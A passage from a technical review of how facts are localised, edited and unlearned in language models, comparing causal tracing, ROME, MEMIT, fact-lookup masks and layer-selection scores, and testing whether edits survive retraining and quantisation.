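where P′ is the slope of P. The formula follows the neuron from zero up to its actual value cᵢ and averages the slope along the way, which avoids the flat-curve problem of attribution patching. With only one neuron varying, the integral works out to exactly P(cᵢ) − P(0). If switching the neuron off lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.82, its score is 0.08. In practice, researchers approximate the integral by computing the gradient at a number of points, which is expensive.

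Dai and colleagues made the right answer more probable by amplifying the neurons they had found. Later results cast doubt on how specific such neurons are to facts. Niu and colleagues used the same technique to find neurons for grammatical patterns, and changing the neurons usually shifted probabilities without changing the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues found that different wordings of the same fact can lead to different neurons. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason some researchers look for directions in activation space instead.

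Even a neuron with a large effect may only pass on information it received from elsewhere. The claim that its value vector stores the fact assumes that the MLP works as a lookup table. Meng and colleagues held a version of this view, in which the MLP's second matrix is the memory, and unlearning methods still build on it. For example, *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) erases facts by rewriting that matrix. But Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well. If so, the architecture doesn't determine which one stores Montana's sport, and a location found for one fact may not hold for another.

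### Tests with planted information

The surest way to check a localisation method is to test it on information whose location is already known. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) did this in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, using 156 sentences defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as the gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they could not have seen the sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of a model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its value vectors at random, and trained only those until the copy had memorised the sentence. They then measured how many of the trained vectors each method could find.

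They compared five methods. Two of them, Hard Concrete and Slimming, come from research on shrinking networks and learn a mask over the neurons. Hard Concrete minimises

(loss on the memorised text) + λ · (penalty on the number of active neurons)

while the model's own weights stay frozen, so it searches for a small set of neurons that can still produce the text. The other three score neurons one at a time, by integrated gradients, by switching each one off, or from its activation.

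All five methods did far better than chance, and the two that learn a mask did best. When 0.1% of the neurons were planted and Hard Concrete chose 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. But because it chose five times as many neurons as were planted, at least four in five of its choices were wrong. Much of a mask built from those choices would cover weights unrelated to the sentence.

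For their other benchmark, Chang and colleagues used passages that models had memorised during pretraining, including poems, Bible verses and postal addresses. Nobody knows where these are stored, so they switched off the chosen neurons and checked whether the model forgot the target passage but remembered the others. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9B with 0.5% of the neurons switched off. Accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model predicts correctly.

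| Method | Change in accuracy on target passage (points) | Change in accuracy on other memorised passages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated gradients lowered accuracy on other passages less than Hard Concrete did, but it also removed much less of the target. When Hard Concrete switched off only 0.1% of the neurons, accuracy fell by 29.2 points on the target and by 3.8 on other passages. So at a similar level of forgetting, the two methods harmed other passages about equally, and Hard Concrete switched off a fifth as many neurons.

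Chang and colleagues scored neurons by switching them off one at a time, then switched off many together. This scoring method did not give the best results. The effects of switching off single neurons don't simply add up, partly because one neuron can make up for the loss of another. Causal tracing also scores components separately, so it may have the same weakness when researchers use it to choose a group of them.

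When removing neurons damaged the model's recall of passages other than the target, those passages were often related to it. Removing the neurons for one address damaged recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had missed neurons specific to the target or whether the model uses the same neurons for several related texts. If the neurons are shared, better localisation would not help.

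They also tested whether a passage is concentrated in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, they switched off either 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers or the same total number, about 300, in a single layer. Spreading the neurons across layers erased the target passage far more effectively. The exception was layer 1, where switching off neurons also damaged other passages. For passages memorised word for word, a mask that covers three adjacent layers would therefore leave most of the relevant neurons frozen. Facts about athletes may behave differently, because a model can express them in many ways.

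## Does finding where a fact is processed tell you where to edit it?

Causal tracing measures which activations help a model recall a fact, but it is a poor guide to which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the strength of a fact's trace at a layer is almost unrelated to how well an edit there works. Guo and colleagues later reported that a different kind of localisation does help. Their edits to the MLPs that look up a fact held up better when the question format changed. Most of this evidence comes from model editing, which replaces a fact with a false one, so it may not fully apply to unlearning.

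### How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit. Their traces of GPT-2 XL pointed to the middle MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, so they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one of those MLPs. They treated the MLP's second matrix, W, as a memory that converts keys into values. The key k is the list of coefficients c₁ to cₙ at that token, and the value Wk is the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream.

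To make a model answer that Joe Montana plays baseball, ROME takes three steps:

1. It computes a key k* for Joe Montana by averaging the coefficients over a set of texts that end with his name, each with a different random opening.
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "baseball" when v* replaces the MLP's output at the end of the name. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Joe Montana is a", so that the rest of what it knows about him stays much the same.
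3. It changes W so that the key k* produces v*.

The last step has an exact solution:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) aᵀ / (aᵀk*), with a = C⁻¹k*

The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes how keys overlap in ordinary text. Multiplying the new W by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction as the output for k*, scaled by aᵀk / aᵀk*. If that ratio is 0.1 for another quarterback, his value shifts by a tenth as much as Montana's. The factor C⁻¹ keeps the ratio small for keys that resemble Montana's only in ways that most keys do. ROME can change every entry of W, so its edit is local only in that it changes no other matrix.

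*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. The researchers traced GPT-J and selected the whole range of MLPs that appeared critical, instead of a single one. MEMIT then stores a portion of each new fact in every layer of that range. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the change to W in each layer as

(M − WK) Kᵀ (C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

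where the columns of K are the keys of the new facts and the columns of M are the values they should produce. With a single fact, this moves the layer's output s/(1+s) of the way to its target, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. An unusual key therefore gets almost the full change, and a common one gets less.

Some researchers still choose layers this way. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traced Gemma-2-2B and picked layers 3 to 10, where the MLPs seemed to matter most compared with attention. It also ran MEMIT on the same 1,000 facts with eight candidate bands of layers, a more direct check than tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements, skipped tracing and used ROME at the default layer of an editing toolkit.

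To test whether tracing finds the right layer to edit, a researcher has to edit the same facts at other layers too. A high success rate at the traced layer is not enough evidence. ROME produced the intended answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test facts in GPT-2 XL, but ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer did so for 99.6%.

### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

Hase and colleagues ran this test separately on each of 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers and measured the share of the lost probability that this recovered. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit (4 to 9), for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

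They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one layer, and repeated this at nine layers spread through the model. They scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.51 has achieved half of the possible increase and scores 0.5.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit scores. Tracing alone explained 1.6% of the variation. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding tracing raised that to 94.8%.

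Tracing might still have been useful for other kinds of edit, so they tried several. The table shows some of the results for GPT-J.

| Goal of the edit | Method | Variation explained by layer | By layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Make the right answer less probable | Fine-tuning one layer | 64.3% | 64.6% |
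| Make the right answer less probable | MEMIT, five layers | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Make the right answer more probable | Fine-tuning one layer | 38.3% | 39.3% |
| Produce the right answer despite noise in the name | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the largest gain from tracing among the 20 combinations of goal and method tested. That task has little practical use, but it gives the model the same kind of noisy input as causal tracing does. Even on this task, editing the same early-to-middle layer for every fact worked better than using causal tracing to choose the layer for each fact.

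Most of the variation behind ROME's 94.7% must come from failures at layer 28, the last layer tested, because ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer. Choosing among those other layers could improve the score by only about three points, and no guide can predict much when nearly all edits succeed. But causal tracing also predicted little when there was more left to explain. For fine-tuning to lower the right answer's probability, over a third of the variation was unexplained, and tracing accounted for less than 1% of that remainder.

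Hase and colleagues tuned each method on 100 facts at layer 6 of GPT-J and then used the same settings at every other layer. As with RMU's fixed steering strength, this may make the other layers look worse than they are. It matters less for the conclusion about tracing, because all the facts edited at a given layer had the same settings.

The result held in further checks. Hase and colleagues repeated the ROME experiment with GPT-2 XL, with a dataset of naturally worded questions, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero. They also looked separately at 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing should be most useful for these facts, because if a fact is spread out, any layer might hold part of it. Even here, adding the tracing results raised the explained variation in edit success only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

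Unlearning a fact can also damage similar facts. Hase and colleagues measured how much each edit changed the answers for neighbouring subjects, such as Marseille after an edit to Paris. When the goal was to make the right answer less probable, layer and tracing together explained at most 5.9% of the variation in this measure, so neither was much help in predicting which edits would harm neighbouring facts. The best layer to edit also depended on the measure. Later layers were generally better for preserving the model's general description of the subject, while earlier layers mostly did better on the other measures.

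### How an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override a fact stored at another. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and later layers receive only the total.
2. At the end of "Joe Montana", several MLPs may each contribute to the answer "football".
3. An edited MLP can outweigh them if it contributes enough to "baseball" before attention moves the answer to the end of the prompt.
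4. ROME searches for whatever value produces the new answer, so it can usually find a contribution that is large enough.
5. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can control the answer, which is different from having stored the original fact.

Suppose the MLPs in layers 3 to 5 together add 6 points to the score for "football". If an edit at layer 9 adds 10 points to "baseball", the model will answer "baseball", even though the weights in layers 3 to 5 have not changed. Causal tracing on the original model would correctly point to layers 3 to 5, but the edit at layer 9 would still work.

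The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the position of the edited layer hardly matters. Later layers depend on receiving suitable input from earlier ones, and Hase et al. point out, citing Zhao et al. (2021), that rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng et al. cite the same work as evidence that layers can change places with little effect. Both could be right if neighbouring layers are fairly interchangeable and distant ones are not. Hase et al. present the override explanation as a hypothesis and leave it to others to test.

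*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) gives some support to the idea that an edit overrides a fact rather than erasing it. The paper measures how much each layer adds to the score of an answer after a MEMIT edit. In one model, edited in layers 13 to 17, the MLPs in those layers contributed only a little more than before the edit, while attention in later layers contributed far more. In another model, edited in layers 4 to 8, the MLPs' contribution barely changed, and the jump in attention's contribution came at layers 17 to 22. The edited answer seems to outscore the original because later attention strongly amplifies it. However, these measurements can't establish whether the old fact is still in the weights.

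The same mechanism is a problem for unlearning. In the example, an edit to layer 9 could subtract 6 points from "football" and cancel what layers 3 to 5 contribute. The model would stop giving the answer, but a little further training might restore it by undoing that edit. Hase and colleagues included edits that lower the probability of the right answer, and tracing didn't predict how well those edits worked either. But they judged success by the model's answers, so they couldn't tell whether an edit had removed a fact or cancelled it.

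### Editing the MLPs that look the fact up

Guo and colleagues accept that causal tracing is a poor guide and argue that output tracing in general has this problem. They think editing the extraction components that such methods favour could block one route to the answer but leave "football" in the residual stream, where it could still reach the output by other routes. Editing the components that look up the fact should prevent "football" from entering the stream.

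They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their probes located the lookup layers for the athletes at layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. For CounterFact, path patching in Gemma-2-9B selected 11 of the 42 MLPs, in layers 3 to 5, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17. The localisation is quite coarse, as the resulting mask allows about 1.1 billion weights to be updated to change 16 facts.

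The main experiment used 16 or 64 randomly chosen athletes and replaced each one's sport with one of the other two. Guo and colleagues minimised

λ₁ · (loss on the new answers) + λ₂ · (loss on the other facts) + λ₃ · (loss on general text)

and varied only which weights could change. They compared the lookup mask with masks from causal tracing and attribution patching, with randomly chosen components, with all the MLPs, and with the whole model. The lookup, output-tracing and random masks freed the same number of parameters. The other two necessarily freed more. Later experiments also included random MLPs and versions of the output-tracing masks restricted to MLPs.

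Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for causal tracing, fact lookup and the whole model, then reused those rates for similar masks. This mattered because a poor learning rate can make updating the whole model look much more harmful than necessary. When they changed 16 CounterFact facts in Gemma-7B at the highest rate they tried, accuracy on other facts fell to 9% when they updated the whole model and to 70% with the fact lookup mask. At a rate twenty times lower, accuracy was 98% or 99% with both methods. The lookup mask was less sensitive to a poor learning rate, but it had no advantage on this measure when the rate was well chosen.

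### Does the new answer hold up in another format?

Guo and colleagues edited the models by training them on one type of sentence, such as "Fact: Joe Montana plays the sport of". To check whether the change went further, they asked for the same information as a multiple-choice question with four sports. On the athlete task, averaged over the three models, edits to the lookup MLPs achieved more than 40% higher accuracy on the new answer than the other edits they compared. All the edits had done about equally well on the original sentence, so they differed in how far the change carried over. Guo and colleagues hadn't used the multiple-choice results for tuning, so this gap is stronger evidence than one on the measure they had optimised.

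The first version of the paper, from October 2024, gives exact figures for a related test in which Guo and colleagues edited Gemma-7B to change 16 athletes' sports to golf. The first two columns show how often the model still gave the original sport, so lower is better.

| Weights free to change | Original sport, trained prompt | Original sport, multiple choice | Accuracy on other athletes | MMLU |
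|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 44.7% | 89.5% | 99.8% | 61.2% |
| Causal tracing | 58.6% | 94.5% | 99.4% | 61.3% |
| Fact lookup | 0.1% | 10.8% | 97.0% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 88.3% | 87.5% | 98.8% | 61.4% |
| All MLPs | 0.1% | 16.6% | 96.5% | 57.4% |
| Whole model | 35.4% | 15.5% | 89.0% | 57.3% |

The output-tracing and random edits had often failed even on the prompt they were trained on, so their high multiple-choice scores are weak evidence about location. Those edits may just have needed more training. Comparing the lookup mask with editing all MLPs is more informative because both edits worked on the trained prompt. They differ by 5.8 points on multiple-choice questions, or about one athlete out of 16. The lookup mask's larger advantage is that it left the MMLU score almost four points higher.

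On CounterFact, the lookup mask also did best on multiple-choice questions. In the first version's test with 16 facts in Gemma-2-9B, the model still chose the original answer 29.5% of the time after editing with the lookup mask, compared with 39.0% after editing all the MLPs and 48.1% after editing the components chosen by causal tracing. When the questions were only reworded, the original answer appeared about 3% of the time with either the lookup mask or causal tracing. The two also had almost the same effect on neighbouring facts. The lookup mask's advantage over causal tracing therefore appeared only when the question format changed.

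Guo and colleagues also tried editing an entire sport, for example by changing every basketball player's sport to golf. Averaged over the three models and three sports, most masks did about equally well, with fact lookup slightly ahead on multiple-choice questions. This may be because a single change near the end of the model, from "basketball" to "golf", would be enough for all the athletes. Changing 16 athletes who play different sports requires the model to tell them apart, which an edit to shared extraction components can't easily do. Removing a whole area of knowledge, such as the hazardous biology in WMDP, may be more like the whole-sport task than the 16-athlete task, where the lookup mask did best.

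Replacing a fact is also easier to judge than removing it. After a replacement, the model should choose the new answer and never the old one, whereas after removal it should be right about as often as guessing, which is 25% of the time with four options. Guo and colleagues tested removal by training Gemma-7B to forget that basketball players play basketball. On multiple-choice questions, it was then right 11.0% of the time with the lookup mask, 19.6% with the whole model trainable and 27.9% with all the MLPs trainable. They counted the lowest score as the best, but the right answer was "basketball" every time, so a model could score below 25% by learning to avoid that word. Training all the MLPs gave the score closest to 25%.

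Causal tracing did worse in this test. Editing the parameters chosen with this method reduced accuracy on the trained prompt to 20.1%, but the model still answered 84.9% of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

### Can retraining bring the old answer back?

To test relearning, Guo and colleagues split the athletes whose facts they had edited into two halves. They retrained the model on the original sports of one half for 20 iterations, then tested it on the other half. The retraining never mentioned the second half, so any improvement there suggests that editing had not removed the old knowledge.

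As much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back with causal tracing, compared with about 20% with the lookup mask. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so 20% is no sign that the model had recovered the knowledge.

Guo and colleagues describe the results for the whole model, all MLPs, random components and random MLPs as competitive with those for fact lookup, so the gap between 63% and 20% doesn't show that fact lookup was the reason for the resistance to relearning. If edits to randomly chosen weights resist relearning nearly as well, most of the gap comes from how badly output tracing did. The multiple-choice results are better evidence for fact lookup, because there it also outperformed the random masks.

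In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues tested relearning after removing facts instead of replacing them. They made Gemma-7B forget the sports of 16 athletes and then retrained it on two of them. Accuracy on all 16 stayed near the guessing rate whether unlearning had updated only the parameters in the lookup mask or the whole model. With the other masks, the model answered correctly for all 16. On this test, one of the two approaches that worked therefore required no localisation. However, updating the whole model did much more damage elsewhere, lowering accuracy on other athletes to 57%.

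The relearning test was informative only on the athlete task. When an entire sport had changed, every model regained 100% accuracy after retraining, because a model that learns that half of the group plays basketball can guess that the rest do too. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%, because the facts are mostly unrelated and retraining on some of them reveals little about the others.

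Guo and colleagues also tried to recover the answers without changing any weights, by optimising a few extra vectors at the end of the prompt. This mostly failed for all the masks, except on the athlete task in Gemma-2-9B. There, accuracy rose above 60% after output-tracing edits but stayed below 40% after edits to the lookup MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model.

### What remains in the activations

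If an edit prevents the model from looking up "football", a probe should no longer detect that sport in the activations. Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes they had not edited, then applied them to the edited ones. After output-tracing edits, the probes still detected the original sport with almost 100% accuracy in some early layers. After lookup edits, they detected the original sport least often, and detected the new sport earlier and more consistently than after edits using any other mask.

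The location of the edits explains some of this difference. An edit cannot affect activations before the first layer it changes, and output tracing mostly selected later MLPs in Gemma-7B, so the original sport was bound to remain readable in earlier layers. Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers, so editing those layers was likely to change the probes' results. The experiment does confirm that the old information remains available after output-tracing edits. In Gemma-2-9B, however, editing random MLPs, all the MLPs or the whole model was competitive with fact lookup.

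### Is the advantage just a matter of size?

Even if two masks make the same number of weights trainable, one edit might change more of them and generalise better for that reason. To control for this, Guo and colleagues trained no weights and instead learned which ones to set to zero within each location, with a penalty that kept the number small. By varying the cut-off, they could compare edits that zeroed the same number of weights.

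When the task was to forget basketball, deleting far fewer weights was enough to bring accuracy on the trained prompt to zero if the deletions were at the output-tracing locations. But only deletions in the lookup MLPs reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions. With the same number of weights changed, editing the lookup MLPs also did better on the athlete and CounterFact tasks, though the two methods did not differ significantly on paraphrases or neighbouring facts. This is good evidence that the number of changed weights does not explain the lookup method's advantage on multiple-choice questions.

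It also provides a check on the idea that output tracing does badly because it concentrates changes in the extraction components. For 16 CounterFact facts, Guo and colleagues compared deletions of about six million weights in total:

| Location | Share of extraction heads deleted | Share of extraction MLPs deleted | Share of lookup MLPs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.60% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
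| Causal tracing | 0.11% | 0.15% | 0.13% |
| All MLPs | 0% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| Whole model | 1.3% | 0.12% | 0.10% |

With attribution patching and with whole-model editing, the extraction heads did lose a larger share of their weights. The pattern is weak for causal tracing, which deleted slightly more from the extraction MLPs than from the lookup MLPs, and less from the extraction heads than from either. Its mask had included 36% of the lookup parameters and 30% of the extraction parameters. The number of deleted weights only roughly measures how much a mechanism changes, but something else may explain causal tracing's poor results on this task.

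### Where the two results agree

Guo and colleagues presented their 2025 ICML paper as a challenge to the view that localisation is useless for editing. Their abstract keeps the first version's claims, including better resistance to relearning. But in their experiments, edits based on causal tracing often did no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes did much worse, which supports what Hase and colleagues had found. The disagreement is over whether other ways of locating a fact fail too, a question Hase and colleagues had explicitly left open.

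The two teams also tested different things. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing an individual fact identifies the best layer to edit for that fact. Guo and colleagues chose one set of MLPs for an entire group of facts, and never tested whether a fact looked up in layer 3 needs a different edit from one looked up in layer 7, so their results aren't evidence for choosing a separate location for each fact. They edited CounterFact in four batches of 16, partly because different facts might be in different places. Batching made the edits slightly more robust, but that could also be because they edited fewer facts at a time.

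The results on where to edit are surprisingly similar. Hase and colleagues found that always editing an early-to-middle MLP worked better than choosing the layer by causal tracing. The MLPs that look up facts about athletes were in layers 2 to 7 or 2 to 8 of models with 28 to 42 layers. RMU edits layers 5 to 7 by default, which is within both ranges. Someone who edited a block of fairly early MLPs without reading either paper would have chosen much the same weights.

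Guo and colleagues' controls don't rule out this simpler rule. They compared the lookup MLPs with randomly chosen MLPs and with all MLPs, but apparently not with an equally large block of early layers chosen without any analysis. For the athletes, such a block would overlap too much with the lookup layers for the comparison to be useful. CounterFact would be a better test, because in Gemma-2-9B its lookup MLPs also included layers 14 to 17. If editing the lookup MLPs worked better there than editing layers 2 to 12, with the same number of weights and equally careful tuning, the analysis would have improved on the simpler rule.

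That analysis also takes a lot of work, and Guo and colleagues did it for short facts with one-word answers. An answer that draws on hazardous biology knowledge may combine many facts and several steps of reasoning, so there is no single name at which to look for the lookup stage.

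## Can a score computed in advance replace the search over layers?

A score computed in advance can replace the search over layers, but most methods that use one still need other settings tuned. The best evidence comes from TULIP, which chooses a layer separately for each token of an answer and did better than any single layer in a small test. Scores based on causal tracing have mostly selected the early-to-middle layers that researchers already edit by default.

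### Scores from causal tracing

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, use causal tracing to choose a block of neighbouring layers. They score the MLP in layer ℓ by

CE(ℓ) = average over prompts and tokens of (p_restored − p_corrupted)

where p_restored and p_corrupted are the probabilities of the right answer in causal tracing's restored and corrupted runs. They then turn the scores into a mask:

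1. They take the N layers with the highest scores and put them in order of depth.
2. Starting with the middle layer of that list, they place a window of s consecutive layers around it.
3. They accept the window if more than half of its layers are on the list. Otherwise they try the next deeper layer on the list, and if no window passes, they use the first one.

Suppose the ten highest-scoring layers are 2 to 9, 12 and 20, and the window holds four layers. The sixth layer on the list is layer 7, so the window covers layers 6 to 9. All four are on the list, so unlearning changes the second MLP matrix in each and freezes everything else.

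Tracing takes too much computation to repeat for every unlearning task, so Fang and colleagues run it once per model, on the 1,000 general facts that Meng and colleagues used. They report that the scores follow a similar pattern on other datasets. Running it once means that the mask is the same whether the target is Harry Potter or hazardous biology. A score computed without the forget set can help choose a good default for a model, but it can't locate a particular piece of knowledge.

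Such a default could still be useful. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer matters a great deal, but that tracing an individual fact does little to show where to edit it. An average over 1,000 facts might identify layers that suit most of them.

Fang and colleagues compared their chosen layers, 6 to 9, with five other groups: layers 3 to 6, 12 to 15, 21 to 24, 3 to 9 and 14 to 20. Editing the middle or deep groups did not remove the knowledge. Results varied little within layers 4 to 9, which include RMU's default of layers 5 to 7. The score therefore excluded bad layers, but the test showed no advantage over the usual choice.

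The comparison with RMU itself points the same way. On Zephyr-7B, where Li and colleagues had developed RMU, KUDA and RMU did almost equally well:

| Model | Method | WMDP biosecurity | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 29.2% | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | KUDA | 29.9% | 26.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | RMU | 36.5% | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | KUDA | 28.4% | 26.2% | 68.9% |

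KUDA did much better on Qwen3-8B, which Fang and colleagues attribute to RMU's poor fit with that model's architecture. But KUDA uses a different loss and filters its gradients to protect the retain set, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of layers contributed. On a harder version of WMDP, replacing the gradient filter with an ordinary weighted retain loss lowered KUDA's MMLU score from 55.5% to 52.5%, so at least part of its advantage comes from something other than the layer score.

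Lin and colleagues chose layers for ZeroUnlearn in much the same way. They traced the same 1,000 facts through three models, found that the MLPs with the largest effects were in consecutive layers, and edited those layers. When they removed 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability of the original answer fell from 22.1% to zero. It fell only to 13.8% with MEMIT and 21.9% with ROME. Since ROME and MEMIT were also developed from causal tracing, the difference probably has more to do with how each method rewrites the weights than with how its layers were chosen. The main experiments don't compare ZeroUnlearn's layers with any others.

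Such layer rules may also transfer badly between model sizes. An entry to the SemEval 2025 unlearning competition used causal evidence to decide which layers to freeze. It kept 88% of the original MMLU accuracy in a model with one billion parameters, but lost 46% in a model with seven billion.

### Comparing forget and retain gradients

A score can also take the forget set into account. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, compare how strongly each layer affects the forget loss and the retain loss:

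score(ℓ) = ‖∇ℓ L_forget‖ / (‖∇ℓ L_retain‖ + ε)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the weights of layer ℓ, the double bars denote its length, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A layer with a forget gradient of length 6 and a retain gradient of length 2 scores about 3. A layer where both gradients have length 10 scores about 1, so it ranks lower even though it would allow faster forgetting.

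The ratio compares how much a small step in one layer can affect each loss. A step of length ρ can raise the forget loss by at most about ρ times the length of the forget gradient, and it can change the retain loss by at most about ρ times the length of the retain gradient. These are only upper limits, and the damage from a particular step also depends on the angle between the two gradients, which can't be computed from their lengths.

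Ranjan and colleagues compute the scores once, before unlearning. They train only the layers that score above a threshold, up to a maximum of k. If the model still reproduces too much of the forget set, they add the layer with the next-highest score and train again. The method takes much less compute than causal tracing because it scores every layer with one backward pass on each set.

A score computed in advance still requires a threshold, a starting number of layers and a stopping criterion. The threshold is unlikely to transfer well between tasks. If the retain gradients were twice as large in every layer, the ranking would stay the same but all the scores would halve, and many layers might drop below the threshold.

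The table shows how the choice of layers affected results on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. Memorisation measures how closely the model's continuations match the forget-set text, and utility measures the quality of its answers on the retain set. Both run from 0 to 10.

| Layers free to change | Memorisation (lower is better) | Utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.80 | 2.90 |
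| Highest-scoring layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Two highest-scoring layers | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Four highest-scoring layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Eight highest-scoring layers | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Twelve layers from all depths | 1.28 | 2.80 |
| Layers 1 to 4 | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| Full method, with a growing set | 1.24 | 2.90 |

The highest-scoring layers were mostly in the middle and upper parts of the model, and they did far better than the first four layers. But Ranjan and colleagues didn't test whether four layers picked at random from the upper half would have done just as well. They also don't report how many layers the full method used, so it is unclear how far its budget grew.

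Two other details make the results hard to interpret. In Llama-2-7B, the method trained seven million parameters, fewer than half the number in just one of its attention matrices. Ranjan and colleagues explain that they enable only certain parts of each selected layer, so the layer score doesn't fully determine the mask. More worryingly, the original Llama-3.2-1B has exactly the same four scores, with the same standard deviations, on TOFU, BBC news articles, Harry Potter books and a privacy benchmark. Such different texts would be very unlikely to produce identical results, so the figures need independent replication.

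### Does a local edit survive rounding?

Developers often quantise a finished model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. If the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, each weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ)

Rounding the weights can undo unlearning. If Δ is 0.10, weights of 0.32 and 0.34 both round to 0.3, so an unlearning update that moved a weight from one to the other would disappear.

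Ranjan and colleagues argue that training fewer layers forces each weight to change more, so more of the changes survive quantisation. They measured memorisation in Llama-3.2-1B before and after quantisation, and compared their approach with SURE, which updates a sparse set of modules.

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, all weights | 4.24 | 5.32 | 5.94 |
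| NPO, all weights | 2.06 | 3.12 | 3.68 |
| NPO with SURE | 1.60 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Gradient-ratio layers | 1.24 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

After quantisation to 4 bits, the gradient-ratio method still had less memorisation than both global updates, but its memorisation score had almost doubled, a larger relative increase than NPO's. SURE started with more memorisation than the gradient-ratio method but did equally well at 4 bits. The gradient-ratio method's utility advantage over NPO also nearly disappeared, with scores of 2.04 and 2.00.

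The proposed mechanism has some support. With the gradient-ratio method, 5.6% of the updated weights moved by at least half a rounding step, compared with 0.9% for NPO. However, NPO updated every weight in the model, so its 0.9% may be many more weights. Training an equally small set of random layers might also produce larger changes per weight. Without that control, the experiment is better evidence for concentrating updates in a few layers than for using gradient ratios to choose those layers.

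### Where an answer becomes complete

KUDA and the gradient-ratio rule both use one set of layers for a whole forget set. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *TULIP* that the right layer differs between answers, and even between tokens of the same answer.

Their main experiment used two copies of Llama-3.1-8B. One had learned about all 200 TOFU authors, and the other about only 190 of them. For each token in an answer about the missing ten, the researchers did the following:

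1. They gave both models the question and the correct answer up to that token.
2. They took the first model's residual stream vector at the last position in some layer, and put it in the same place in the second model.
3. They let the second model's remaining layers compute the next token.

The second model predicted 61% of the tokens correctly without the transplanted vector and 100% with it. The 61% is presumably because much of an answer is ordinary wording. The model hadn't been trained on these authors, so the vector must have supplied the missing information. Causal tracing can't establish this, because it restores activations in a model that already stores the fact, and the later layers may supply whatever is missing.

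The 100% figure is less surprising for vectors taken from the top of the model. After the last layer, only a normalisation step and the final matrix remain, so a transplanted vector should nearly always bring its answer with it. How early the transplant starts to work is more informative, and Kim and colleagues found that this varied widely between tokens. They define the boundary for an input x as

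ℓ*(x) = the lowest layer from which every transplant gives the right token

The model forms the answer in the layers up to this boundary. The remaining layers only need to read the answer out, which even a model that never learned the fact can do. Kim and colleagues conclude that unlearning should disrupt the first stage and leave the second alone.

In practice, developers don't have a second model that never saw the forget set. TULIP therefore uses the logit lens to estimate the boundary as the lowest layer from which the correct token stays in first place. If "Karachi" ranks first at layer 18, second at layer 19, and first again from layer 20 onward, the estimated boundary is layer 20. Kim and colleagues also tried two newer lenses that require training, but the logit lens best distinguished layers before the true boundary from those after it.

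At the boundary, TULIP minimises

L_forget = average of cos²(h, w)

where h is the normalised residual stream vector and w is the row of the final matrix for the token to be forgotten. The loss reaches zero when the two vectors are perpendicular, at which point the logit lens gives the token a score of zero. A retain loss keeps the vectors for retain-set text close to their original values at every layer.

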